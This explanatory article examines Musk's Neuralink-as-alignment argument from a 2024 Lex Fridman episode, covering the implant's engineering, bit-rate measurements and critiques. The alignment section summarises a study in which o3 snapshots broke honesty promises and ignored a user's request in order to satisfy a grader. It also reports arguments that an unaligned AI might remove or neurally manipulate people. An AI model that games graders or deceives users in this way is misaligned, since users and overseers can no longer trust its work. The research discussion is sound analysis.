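# Elon Musk and the Neuralink team on human–AI symbiosis (Lex Fridman Podcast #438, August 2024)

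## The episode, the speakers and the implant

Neuralink is an American company that Elon Musk co-founded in 2016. It makes a brain–computer interface (BCI), a device that connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals into it. On 2 August 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman published a conversation of more than eight hours with Musk, three Neuralink staff and Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive the company's implant. Most of it covers surgery, electronics and life with paralysis, but in the opening part Musk describes a much larger purpose for the implant. People communicate more slowly than computers, and Musk thinks this gap will make it hard for people to stay relevant beside very capable AI, or to keep such AI doing what they want. An implant that let people communicate faster might help. Musk calls the result human–AI symbiosis, a close working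 union of people and AI that depends on fast communication between them.

The terms "superintelligence" and "alignment" come up throughout. Superintelligence usually means AI more capable than people, but Musk uses it to mean AI smarter than all humans combined. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what people want it to pursue. Musk's proposal is a response to the danger that a system could be superintelligent without being aligned.

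The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* opens with Fridman explaining that he spoke with each guest individually. Musk comes first and takes 88 minutes. Most of what he says about Neuralink falls in the first 35, which also include Fridman's account of drinking ayahuasca in the Amazon. Then come DJ Seo, Neuralink's co-founder and president; Matthew MacDougall, its head neurosurgeon; Bliss Chapman, who leads its brain interface software; and finally Arbaugh, with Chapman adding occasional comments. Musk makes his claims about AI before the engineers are interviewed, and Fridman never asks them to defend those claims, which affects how much weight the episode deserves as evidence.

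### From neuron to cursor

Seo, an electrical engineer by training, gives the fullest account of the device. Neurons signal to one another in electrical pulses called spikes, each about a millisecond long. An electrode can pick out a single neuron's spikes only from within about 100 microns, roughly the width of a human hair. Farther away, spikes from different neurons blur together, so recording single neurons requires electrodes inside the brain. Seo compares electrodes on the scalp to a listener outside a football stadium, who can guess from the cheering how the game is going but doesn't know the score and can't hear what the players say in the huddle.

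Neuralink puts its electrodes into the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The implant has 1,024 electrodes, 16 on each of 64 threads, which are flexible wires less than five microns thick. The staff use "channel" and "electrode" interchangeably. The threads go into a fold of the motor cortex called the hand knob, which is active when a person moves a hand or imagines moving it. It stays active after a spinal injury. Surgeons find it by scanning the brain while the patient thinks about wiggling a finger.

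MacDougall opens a hole in the skull about an inch across and marks the target area on a screen. A robot then inserts the threads, which are too fine to place by hand, one at a time with a needle, steering around the blood vessels. The body of the implant is about as wide as a US quarter, is mostly battery, and screws into the hole.

The implant samples each electrode just under 20,000 times a second at ten bits a sample, which produces about 200 million bits a second across all 1,024 electrodes. Seo says radios can carry that much, but not easily inside a head, where the device must stay cool enough not to harm the surrounding tissue. A chip in the implant therefore discards nearly all of the data. It checks the waveform at each electrode for the characteristic shape of a spike and sends only whether one occurred. Chapman describes the result as a yes or no per electrode per millisecond.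 This is about a million bits a second in total, and they compress well because spikes are sparse.

Bluetooth carries the result to a phone or computer, where software called the decoder turns the recorded brain signals into an intended action. This is possible because neurons in the motor cortex fire faster or slower depending on which movement the person intends. The decoder has to be calibrated to each user. During calibration, a cursor drifts across the screen by itself, the user tries to follow it by intention alone, and a neural network learns which firing patterns go with which direction. The network then runs live and the user controls the cursor. Chapman points out that, unlike in an ordinary machine-learning project, the right answers it learns from have to be guessed, because nobody can see what a paralysed person is trying to do. Arbaugh spends 40 to 45 minutes in calibration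 when he wants a really good model.

In this trial, Arbaugh's implant only reads signals from his brain. The electrodes can also stimulate neurons, and Seo says the company has demonstrated this for years in other work, but it disabled the function in the hardware for the first human study. Musk cares most about output from the brain, which the implant provides. But Chapman describes the device as a computer mouse, and it doesn't support the two-way flow of thoughts that "symbiosis" may suggest.

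### The first patient

Arbaugh was paralysed from the shoulders down in 2016 while diving into a lake, probably by a blow to the head from one of the friends running in beside him. Before the implant, he used a tablet with a stylus held between his teeth. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) explains that a caregiver had to put the stylus in place, that he could use it only while sitting upright, and that it kept him from speaking normally. PRIME is the company's first human trial, and its stated aim is to show that the implant is safe and useful in daily life.

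The operation took place in January 2024 at the Barrow Neurological Institute in Phoenix. It lasted about three and a half hours, and the robot's part took about thirty minutes. Within an hour or so of surgery, the team could see spikes appear and disappear as Arbaugh thought about clenching his fist. Soon afterwards he watched a screen of live signals and found one that jumped whenever he tried to move his index finger. His doctors had advised him to keep trying to move his fingers even though they would not respond. He had done so for years, and he thinks the practice helped. At first he steered the cursor by attempting to move his hand. Some weeks later he glanced at the next target before making any attempt, and the cursor moved quickly to it.

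The threads then began to come out. Seo dates the discovery to about four weeks after surgery. Arbaugh noticed first because his control was getting worse, and electrical measurements at the electrodes confirmed that the threads were moving. The human brain moved inside the skull more than the team had expected from its work with animals. Arbaugh heard the news on the day of a planned tour of the company's California site, and his first reaction was that they should operate again to fix it. Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient* reports that the medical team preferred to avoid a second brain operation and gather more information.

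The engineers fixed the problem in software. The implant had been transmitting only individual spikes, and they changed it to transmit spike-band power as well, which is the overall strength of the signal at the frequencies where spikes occur. Neurons too distant to register as separate spikes still add to that total, so an electrode that has moved away from the neurons beside it can still pick up some useful signal. However, each reading is now a number instead of a yes or no, so it takes more data to transmit. Together with better decoding and a revised interface, the change returned Arbaugh's cursor score to its earlier peak and then raised it further.

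Musk tells Fridman that "roughly, I don't know, 10, 15%" of the implant's electrodes were still working. Neuralink's own account from May 2024 mentions only "a number of threads" and a net decrease in effective electrodes. Arbaugh, the patient, said that 85% of the threads had detached, Popular Science reported. That would leave about 150 of the 1,024 electrodes, the top of Musk's range, if the remaining threads stayed fully in place. Arbaugh's figure is for threads rather than electrodes, but the rough size of the loss seems right, and it is much larger than the company's wording suggests.

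Arbaugh's cursor score recovered after the retraction, and he became faster than ever, but with a simpler set of controls. He tells Fridman that he could left-click and right-click by intention before the retraction, and that by the time of the interview he was clicking by holding the cursor over a target for 0.3 seconds. The remaining threads had stopped moving by then, which Seo attributes to scar tissue anchoring them. For the second patient, the surgeons reduced the brain's motion during the operation and the gap beneath the implant, and Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* on that case reported no retraction.

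### An idea older than the implant

Musk gives Fridman almost the same bandwidth argument he was making before Neuralink had a device to implant. In 2016 he described people as "bandwidth limited" in their dealings with computers, and he set out his reasoning at length in the 2017 interview that accompanied the company's launch. He argues that a phone or laptop already works as an extra layer of the mind, so people are cyborgs of a sort, held back by thumbs and keyboards.

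Three weeks before the episode, on 10 July 2024, Musk made his most similar case for symbiosis in a streamed company update, where he and members of his team took questions. The Star's *Elon Musk's Neuralink eyes more test subjects for its brain tech* (2024) covered the event mainly for its news of a second patient. Musk said Neuralink's long-term goal was to reduce the risk from AI. In remarks quoted by Space Daily, he said symbiosis depends on "being able to communicate at a speed AI can follow." He also talked about infrared vision, telepathy and giving people superpowers.

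The August 2024 interview adds little to the idea of human–AI symbiosis, but the evidence around it had changed. The device Musk described in 2017 did not exist yet, and by 2024 a man in Arizona was using a Neuralink implant to play chess.

### What each speaker says it is for

Musk says the first several years are for treating damaged neurons, because a new device carries some unavoidable risk and the people with the most to gain should be the ones to take it. Fortune (2024), reporting on the episode the next day, likewise gave symbiosis as the long-term goal and neuron damage as the first priority. Augmentation, the use of an implant to exceed ordinary human abilities, comes between the two, but Musk is less willing to wait for it. He wants paralysed patients to communicate faster than healthy people do, since they are having the surgery anyway. When Fridman asks whether Neuralink is the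 best current approach to AI safety, Musk answers cautiously, calling it an idea that "may help" and saying he wouldn't want to claim it as a panacea.

None of the three staff members gives that reason for the work. Seo comes closest to Musk's ambitions. He says he often describes the company's goal as exceeding human biology, and he can imagine eight billion people with implants. But his example of exceeding biology is a blind person whose camera also picks up infrared, and in his account implants would treat movement disorders, blindness, depression and obesity before they offered new ways of using machines. His own motives are more personal. He watched grandparents lose themselves to Alzheimer's disease, and he arrived in the United States as a teenager speaking no English. He says he would absolutely have an implant himself, though maybe not right now.

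MacDougall thinks the implant is safe enough that he would have one tomorrow, but he sees no point yet because the present device works a mouse, and "I can already do that." An implant that reads intended speech might change his mind, since a person could silently ask a computer a question and hear the answer. He remarks that this begins to sound like "embedded super intelligence", the closest any of the staff gets to Musk's theme. But he means it as a convenience, and concludes that it would make standardised tests obsolete. His larger hopes are medical and social: people with brain injuries back at work, a dial that turns down suicidal thoughts, and perhaps a public less addicted to outrage. He does hold the surgery to a standard that only augmentation would require. Electrodes placed deep in the brain cause bleeding in about one patient in a hundred, and he wants Neuralink to be a hundred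 or a thousand times safer, so that a healthy person might get an upgrade over lunch.

Chapman focuses on what users need. He has met hundreds of people with spinal injuries or ALS, a disease that gradually takes away movement, and he hears that they want independence, such as being able to text a friend at night without involving a parent, or answer a child before the child runs off. He is happy for them to use eye trackers or mouth sticks if those work well. He says he wants to build the best mouse in the world, good enough for people with paralysis to dominate competitive video gaming within five to ten years.

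Only Musk makes the AI-safety argument. The three employees' silence on it doesn't imply that they disagree, because Fridman puts the question only to Musk, and the employees naturally talk about what they work on, such as threads and scroll bars. Seo and MacDougall do support the case for augmentation, but someone can want faster control of a computer without believing that it would make any AI safer.

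Arbaugh values the implant for everyday use. He can use it lying in bed, without anyone there to set it up, and in one week he used it for 69 hours, about half of them for himself. Scientific American's *What It's like to Live with a Brain Chip* describes him browsing, texting and playing Civilization VI, and complaining that he has to stop and put on a hat that charges the battery. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's chapter list, his conversation turns near the end to future abilities and to controlling Optimus, the humanoid robot that Tesla is developing. He says he took part in the trial to help whoever came next. In the days after the threads came loose, when he did not know whether the cursor would ever work again, he decided to keep supplying data, every day for a year if the team needed it.

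## How fast a person can communicate, with and without an implant

Musk's case for the implant depends on speed, which he and his engineers measure in bits per second. A bit is the information a person gains by learning which of two equally likely things is true. Picking one of four equally likely options takes two bits, one of eight takes three, and one of N takes log₂ N. If some options are more likely than others, the average number of bits is lower, because a listener could have guessed part of the answer. English is very predictable, so a letter in an English sentence carries much less information than a letter drawn at random.

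### Webgrid

Neuralink tests its users with Webgrid, a game in which one square of a grid lights up and the player clicks it as fast as possible. Chapman credits the method to Krishna Shenoy, a neuroscientist at Stanford. The score is:

bits per second = log₂(number of targets) × (correct clicks − incorrect clicks) ÷ seconds

ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* sets out the academic version, which subtracts one from the number of targets because a keyboard needs a delete key. This makes almost no difference on a large grid. The public version of the game, Neuralink's *Play Webgrid*, uses a 35-by-35 grid and also gives credit for using more than one type of click.

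Chapman's record with a mouse shows how the formula works. A 35 by 35 grid has 1,225 targets, so each correct click is worth log₂ 1,225, or about 10.26 bits. Chapman made about 100 correct clicks in a minute, or 1.67 a second, which gives 17.1 bits per second. Ten wrong clicks in the same minute would have cut the score to 15.4.

Chapman says Arbaugh's best score was 8.5. Reaching that on a grid of that size would take about 50 net correct clicks a minute. By Chapman's account, the median Neuralink employee scores 10 with a mouse, and the record for a brain-implant user before Neuralink was 4.2 to 4.6, depending on the paper. The 4.6 may be Arbaugh's own, since Neuralink reported in May 2024 that he set a world record of 4.6 in his first research session. Either way, 8.5 is roughly double the earlier figure. ElonX reports that Neuralink announced a score of 9.51 for Arbaugh in July, before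 the episode came out.

The transcript misquotes Musk as saying that Arbaugh managed to "achieve a bit per second", twice the world record. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* repeated the phrase, with a question about which record he meant. Musk almost certainly said "eight bits per second", which is about twice 4.2.

Webgrid scores leave out the time needed to decide what to say, which matters for Musk's argument. The screen tells the player which square to click, so the score measures only how quickly someone can carry out a choice. Even without that decision time, Chapman guesses that reaction time and visual perception limit the possible score to somewhere above 20 and below 40 bits per second. Musk talks about reaching 100, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years.

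### The 86,400-token sum

Musk tells Fridman that the average person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a whole day. He reasons that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens in that time. Tokens are the pieces of text that language models process, usually a short word or part of a longer one. His calculation counts each token as one bit, which is too low because one bit can only distinguish between two possibilities.

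A better calculation needs an estimate of the information in a word. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses about one bit per character and five characters per word, or five bits per word. Averaging one bit per second over a day then takes 17,280 words, which is an hour and 48 minutes of talking at 160 words a minute, the paper's figure for comfortable narration. Someone who says 16,000 words in a day averages 0.93 bits per second, and someone who talks for five hours at that pace averages 2.8. Musk's conclusion is about right for a fairly quiet person, though his arithmetic doesn't establish it.

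The larger problem is that a daily average includes sleep and silence, when the speed of speech isn't what limits communication. The relevant number for judging whether the body is the limit is the rate while someone is talking, which Christophe Coupé and colleagues measured for 17 languages in 2019. According to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from CNRS, the French national research agency, the languages carry between five and eight bits per syllable. Multiplying each language's figure by its speed in syllables per second gives nearly the same result for all of them, about 39 bits per second.

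At Zheng and Meister's five bits per word, narration would carry only 13 bits per second. Much of the difference between the estimates probably comes from how much context each method lets the listener use to guess what comes next. At the higher estimate, 37 minutes of talking a day is enough to bring the daily average to one bit per second.

Musk imagines AI communicating at terabits per second, and even one terabit per second is more than 25 billion times the 39 bits per second of speech. The correction still changes the case for an implant, because a device would have to exceed 39 bits per second before a healthy person could communicate faster with it than by talking.

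### Speech as compression

Musk thinks speech loses a lot of the speaker's meaning. He says a speaker models the listener's state of mind, compresses a concept into a few syllables, and hopes the listener can reconstruct something close to the original. He calls this lossy compression, the term for shrinking a file by discarding detail, as JPEG does with photographs. He says this compression takes a lot of the brain's computation. A large vocabulary helps because one word can sometimes replace ten. A meme also helps because it calls up a whole structure of ideas the listener already has.

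Musk concedes that compression may be good for people, because being able to say only a few things makes them work out what matters most. He expects people with a faster link to become far more verbose. His first computer had eight kilobytes of memory and he thought about every byte, whereas an iPhone app that only displays "Hello world" now takes up several megabytes, most of it fluff. Still, he says, everyone prefers the computer with more memory.

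The comparison is weaker than it looks because a phone's owner never has to read those megabytes, while somebody has to take in whatever a more verbose person sends. Musk partly acknowledges this when he says the other person would also need a Neuralink to absorb the signals fast enough. As evidence of spare capacity, he says he listens to podcasts at up to double speed. At five bits per word, double-speed narration comes to about 27 bits per second, which is a real gain but far below the factor of 1,000 that he asks Fridman to imagine.

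Some of what Musk counts as loss in speech may be material that the listener never needed. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that two speakers share a language, a history of earlier conversations and a situation. A short sentence can therefore convey a lot, because it only has to update what the listener already knows.

### Why more electrodes do not bring proportionally more output

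Musk expects the data rate to rise steeply as Neuralink adds electrodes, but the implant already records far more data than its user sends. Its electrodes record 200 million bits per second and its radio can send only one million, so Neuralink ran a public competition for better compression software. Arbaugh gets 8.5 bits per second of control, or one bit for about every 24 million recorded. Counting only the roughly 15% of electrodes that still worked, the ratio is one bit for about every 3.5 million.

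This isn't a sign of bad engineering, because the recording describes tiny changes in voltage, and nearly all of that detail is noise or repetition to someone who wants the cursor to go left. Jiang argues that the word "bandwidth" conflates the data an interface can record, the brain states software can tell apart, and the things a person selects, confirms and means to express. Each can grow without the next growing as much. A megabit per second is an ordinary rate for recorded data, and the implant's radio can already carry it, but as a rate of deliberate human output it would be about 118,000 times Arbaugh's.

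Chapman makes the same point as an engineer. He tells Fridman that when Neuralink plots the quality of control against the number of channels, the result is "roughly a log curve", so each doubling of the channels adds about the same improvement. As a simplification, if the score were proportional to the logarithm of the channel count, going from 1,024 channels to about a million would only double it, which is far short of Musk's "orders of magnitude". Consistent with this, Arbaugh set his best scores after most of his threads had come out, thanks to better software and a lot of practice, some of it from two to six in the morning.

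Chapman still wants more channels, for two other reasons. Different neurons correspond to different intended movements, so wider coverage could let a user type with imagined fingers or open a menu by imagining wiggling a toe. More channels should also make control more reliable, because signals drift from day to day and the drift in any one channel would matter less. They might raise the data rate somewhat too, since a user with more kinds of click can convey more with each one.

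### The ten-bit objection

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, go further in a paper from the same month as the interview. They question whether people have any faster thoughts for an implant to transmit. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about ten bits per second, while the senses take in roughly a billion.

They ask how many different actions a person could take in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, which at five bits per word is ten bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that the typist could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and picking one of them takes about ten bits.

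The fingers might be what limits typing speed, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and in one record solve the inspection took about 5.5 seconds, so the competitor took in roughly 12 bits per second. That is close to a typist's rate, even though the hands did very little during the inspection. Memory champions manage about 5 bits per second with binary digits and 18 with a shuffled pack of cards. If perception and memory are about as slow as movement, bypassing the hands won't make communication much faster.

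Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for people's belief that their inner life is far richer than anything they can express. Their explanation is that a person could have any one of about 1,000 thoughts in the next second, and this feels like having them all at once. They predict that Musk, with an implant, would communicate with a computer at about ten bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

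Ten bits per second is a rough figure. The paper's table gives 28 to 45 for reading, 30 to 50 for recognising objects and 39 for speech. A two- or fourfold error hardly matters when the target is a megabit per second, but it would matter a lot to a company hoping to make people twice as fast. Jiang accepts most of the argument but has a more basic reservation. All the measurements come from people doing ordinary tasks with ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings. Whether such a stream exists is still an empirical question.

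Other neuroscientists have mostly questioned what the estimate leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei of Case Western Reserve University objected that it ignores the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He told the New York Times, in a passage reprinted by the blog New Savanna (2024), that if those are included, "you're going to end up with a vastly higher bit rate". Paradromics, a rival implant company, calculated that describing the positions of 14 groups of joints ten times a second, with ten possible positions each, takes about 465 bits per second. This calculation treats each reading as independent of the last, but a knee's position now is a good guide to its position a tenth of a second later, so the true figure for those joints would be lower, though it may still be well above ten bits per second.

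This objection suggests that an implant controlling a robotic body could usefully carry hundreds of bits per second, but it gives less support to Musk's goal of helping people convey thoughts faster. For conscious tasks, Sauerbrei agrees with the paper and calls its findings "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get past the limit, though he added that nobody really knows why it exists.

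An implant could also read more than its user means to say. Jiang gives the example of a word that the brain activates as one of several candidates but the speaker then rejects. A decoder that transmitted this word would have a higher data rate, but the person wouldn't have chosen to say it. Someone has to check the output, and they can do so only at the speed of ordinary attention. Prediction can help, as it does on a phone keyboard, by giving the user fewer choices to make.

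Zheng and Meister's practical advice is less convincing than their measurements. They say that most paralysed people can speak, and so could dictate text or give a robot short commands without an operation. But Arbaugh can speak and still finds the implant useful, and Chapman mentions people who don't want to talk aloud in a doctor's office. People who have lost the ability to speak can't use dictation.

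### Measured speeds in 2025 and 2026

Neuralink's cursor scores have continued to rise slowly. By January 2026, several participants had passed the 8 to 10 bits per second typical of people with a mouse, and one had exceeded 10 within his first week, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). In October, Antipov's *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила* (2026) reported the latest record, 11.32 bits per second. Neuralink had trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of participants' brain recordings, without labels for what they were trying to do, so that it learned patterns that stay stable as individual signals drift. Some decoders then lasted for weeks instead of days, and some users' calibration time fell from ten minutes a day to about ten minutes a week. The company also showed a mode in which the cursor jumps straight to the target it predicts the user wants.

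Antipov warns that laboratories use different tasks and scoring, so comparisons between them need care. Within Neuralink's own series, the best score has risen about two and a half times in under three years, from 4.6 to 11.32 bits per second. A megabit per second is about 88,000 times higher. These scores fit Zheng and Meister's prediction but don't yet confirm it, because the decoders may still be limiting users' speed. The evidence would be stronger if a much better decoder brought no further gain in speed.

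Words per minute is the more useful measure for people who can't speak. The table converts the best results to bits at Zheng and Meister's five bits per word, ignoring errors. It also includes their figures for people without implants.

| Method | Words per minute | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate, attempted typing (2026) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink, imagined typing (2026) | 40 | 3.3 |
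| Stanford, attempted speech (2023) | 62 | 5.2 |
| Neuralink, attempted speech (2026) | 75 | 6.3 |
| University of California, San Francisco, attempted speech (2023) | 78 | 6.5 |
| Advanced typist, no implant | 120 | 10 |
| Narrator, no implant | 160 | 13 |

BrainGate is a long-running academic trial of brain implants. Its typing study, *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), had two participants, one with ALS and one with a spinal cord injury, who both used the system where they lived. They attempted the finger movements for typing on an ordinary keyboard, and a language model corrected the output. Calibration took as few as 30 sentences. The faster participant reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) compares that error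 rate to the accuracy of able-bodied typists.

Neuralink's speech result of 75 words a minute comes from one participant with ALS, in the first week of use, in a trial called VOICE. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reported in October that the decoder chose from a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got 5.8% of words wrong, about one in 17. The trial is due to enrol about six people and mainly measures harm from the device or the surgery over 12 months, with speech performance as a secondary measure. Neuralink, whose goal is 140 words a minute, hasn't said whether the 75 was an average or a peak, or whether the participant was reading set sentences.

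The Chinese technology writer 老孙去也 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, compares this with the university results. Stanford's decoder had a vocabulary of the same size in 2023 but got 23.8% of words wrong, so Neuralink has improved more on accuracy than on speed. The San Francisco team, working with a severely paralysed woman, was already slightly faster, though it used different electrodes, vocabulary and tests.

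The best evidence of long-term use comes from the University of California, Davis. One man with ALS used its speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, producing over 180,000 sentences. Trained relatives could start the system without a researcher present. In tests with prompted sentences, it got 99.2% of words right. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the man works full time.

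Paradromics advertises more than 200 bits per second, much higher than any of these figures. The company got that number by benchmarking the device before its human trial, and it shows how much information the hardware can carry. In September 2026 Paradromics announced that its first human participant, a woman in Michigan with motor neuron disease, had used the implant to speak in real time. She chose her own words and talked to her grandchildren on the phone.

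## Whether a faster link would keep people relevant and AI aligned

Musk makes two arguments based on how slowly people communicate. The first is that people might have little relevance to a very fast AI because they take so long to say anything. The second is that an AI may not be aligned with people because it gets too little information from them to learn what they want. Either argument could be right without the other, and an implant would have to do something different in each case.

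### Talking to a tree

In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, the argument about relevance goes roughly like this:

1. AI will communicate at terabits per second, while people communicate at bits per second.
2. Even a benign AI will "get bored" waiting for a person's few words, because the exchange is "like talking to a tree".
3. People could still matter to such an AI as a "source of will", supplying the purposes it works towards.
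4. A faster link would let people supply those purposes without the wait.

Musk never quite states the last step, but without it the others give no reason to build an implant. *AI as IA* (2025), an ethics paper on using AI to enhance human intelligence, describes as standard the general argument that AI keeps improving and people become obsolete unless they merge with it. The idea about will is less standard. Musk raises it when Fridman asks what use humans would be to a superintelligent species.

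Musk's answer starts with the brain, which he describes as a limbic system that produces drives such as hunger and lust, and a cortex that thinks and plans. The cortex is much smarter, but much of its effort goes into satisfying the limbic system's drives. His main example is how much thought people put into sex. He sees phones and computers as a third layer that serves the other two, with dating apps using a lot of computing to satisfy the same desire. AI might become another intelligent layer that serves the limbic system.

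Fridman replies that people also want power and to relieve suffering. Musk thinks the desire for power is limbic too, and he says of wanting to relieve suffering, "Not everybody does." He accepts that people have some more cerebral goals, such as his own wish to understand the universe.

Musk's argument is weak even on its own numbers. With the implant he wants, a person communicating at a megabit per second would still be a million times slower than an AI at a terabit per second. Someone who talked a million times slower than a narrator would say about one word every four days and take six weeks to finish a ten-word sentence. That is an enormous improvement on ordinary speech, which by the same comparison gives one word every 300 years, but a listener who would be bored talking to a tree would probably be bored by the six-week sentence too. A megabit per second is also far more than Zheng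 and Meister's measurements suggest a person could use.

An AI also may not mind waiting for people. Musk says there is "an eternity" between keystrokes from a computer's point of view, but computers still work for people who type slowly. They can do other work in the meantime, and nothing in their design makes waiting unpleasant. An AI whose goal is to serve people can wait for them, and faster communication doesn't give that goal to an AI that lacks it.

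### Why the cortex serves the drives

The cortex serves the limbic system because the two evolved together in animals that had to eat and mate, and natural selection weeded out animals whose planning ignored those needs, not because signals pass quickly between them. Connecting an AI to a brain, at any speed, wouldn't reproduce that history. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, a forum post that collects arguments on both sides, the pseudonymous writer niplav calls the comparison "leaky" for a related reason. People and a misaligned AI would be separate optimisers with different goals, one smarter than the other, and the two parts of the brain don't behave that way.

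Musk's own example also shows that the arrangement is loose. Natural selection favoured sexual desire because it led to children, but Musk remarks that for modern humans sex is mostly recreational. Selection for having children produced minds that pursue sex even when it doesn't lead to children. Later in the interview he blames falling birth rates for the decline of civilisations. The smarter layer can also overrule the simpler one. Musk describes his habit of deleting more parts from a design than feels comfortable as "a cortical override to a limbic instinct". If AI stood in the same relation to people, it might pursue a distorted version of what they wanted, or sometimes overrule them.

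A machine that serves people's drives may still serve the people badly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought in 2017 that this was already happening. In *The Merge*, a blog post from that year, he described phones that tell people what to do and social media feeds that determine how they feel. Those feeds were very good at satisfying the drives of the limbic system. Altman had found himself "extremely addicted to the internet" until he made a real effort to resist.

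### Knowing what people want

Musk makes the alignment argument when Fridman asks about AI safety. He says he wondered many years ago what would get in the way of aligning AI with "collective human will", and he settled on the low data rate. Someone might sincerely want to make a plant happy, he says, but the plant isn't saying a lot. The steps are:

1. To serve human will, an AI has to know what people want.
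2. People communicate too slowly for it to learn much.
3. A faster link, especially for output, would let it learn more.
4. AI would therefore be better aligned with people.

He thinks output could rise by three, maybe six, orders of magnitude, or a thousand to a million times.

He was still making the argument two years later. 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026) reported a September interview in which he put peak human bandwidth at about 100 bits per second and said that any technology that speeds up human communication would improve alignment between people and machines. He said the link is too slow even if AI is friendly and willing to serve people, but making an AI friendly and willing is most of the alignment problem. The plant example also assumes goodwill, because the person in it already wants the plant to be happy, whereas a logger may know what a tree needs and still cut it down.

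*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the difference in language models. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores a model's outputs and the model learns to score higher. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, then trained copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One set described an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty and a grader that rewarded finishing the task. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers then tested the copies on a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

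A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding finishing, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%, so the grader's supposed preference mattered more after further training. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time even though it had learned from the same documents that its developers wanted honesty.

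One of the transcripts the researchers chose as illustrations shows a simpler case. A user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model understood the request, which took only a few words, but decided to ignore the user and satisfy the grader.

These snapshots had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They do show that a model can know what people want and pursue something else, so better information doesn't necessarily produce better alignment. More feedback may not fix this. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model seeking the grader's approval behaves just like a model seeking the developers' aims whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Training on such cases can't separate the two. Someone who used an implant to approve or reject answers a thousand times faster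 would still be a grader, so the same problem would apply.

A close link could even endanger the person if the AI isn't already aligned. niplav argues that an AI maximising a goal of its own would have a reason to remove anyone who could interfere with its plans. By this argument, merging would help only if the AI was already aligned or didn't maximise anything.

### Whose will the AI would follow

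An implant can convey what one person wants, but Musk talks about collective will, and people want incompatible things. If half a town wants a new road and the other half doesn't, faster links would give an AI more detail about the disagreement but wouldn't show how to settle it. Musk's remark that not everybody wants to relieve suffering illustrates the same problem, which alignment researchers haven't resolved. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 papers in the field, concludes that the questions of what human values are and whose values AI should follow remain under-examined.

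Implants could also bias an AI towards the people who have them, because an AI that learned mainly from the fastest communicators would mainly learn what implant owners want. Musk agrees with Fridman that hundreds of millions of people might have a Neuralink within a couple of decades, but that would still leave out most of the world's eight billion people.

Musk had a partial answer to this in 2016. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, a 2021 forum post, quotes him telling Y Combinator that if anyone who wanted such a link could have it, nobody would need to worry about "some evil dictator AI", because "we are the AI collectively". Wide access would at least spread the power, but it leaves open how eight billion people who are collectively the AI would make decisions.

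### A link that runs both ways

Arbaugh's implant only reads signals, but Musk describes Neuralink as "a generalized input-output device" that also generates them. He tells Fridman that smells and emotions are electrical signals, and that triggering the right neuron could produce a particular scent. This creates a problem for his argument that people matter because their will gives an AI its aims. An AI that can stimulate the brain can alter the drives behind that will. And if its aim is to make the limbic system happy, direct stimulation might be the easiest way.

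niplav raises a related danger, that an unaligned AI with write access to someone's nervous system could take the person over and use them to act in the world. People have had long practice at resisting manipulation through speech, since other people have always tried it, but brains never had to defend themselves against hostile signals at the level of neurons. A read-only link would avoid this particular danger, though the AI might still learn about human psychology faster.

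Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025), in *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions*, worry about a more ordinary kind of abuse. A device that detects the brain's preparations for movement can help a paralysed person guide a robotic arm smoothly. Software with the same access could also nudge that person, within milliseconds and without their noticing, towards choices that benefit somebody else. The researchers want such systems to owe users the loyalty, care and confidentiality that doctors and lawyers owe. They propose building a "guardian" model into the software and passing laws to back it up. This is a sensible response to a company that might exploit its customers, but it is weaker against a misaligned AI because it relies on engineers being able to make the guardian loyal.

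Current devices are far from doing any of this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that they can't read arbitrary thoughts without much cooperation and training from the user. Jiang doubts that stimulation could even give someone a skill like playing the piano, because the skill depends on the player's own hands, muscles and practice. But biasing a person's choice probably requires much less control over the brain than teaching them the piano.

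### What a faster link might still add

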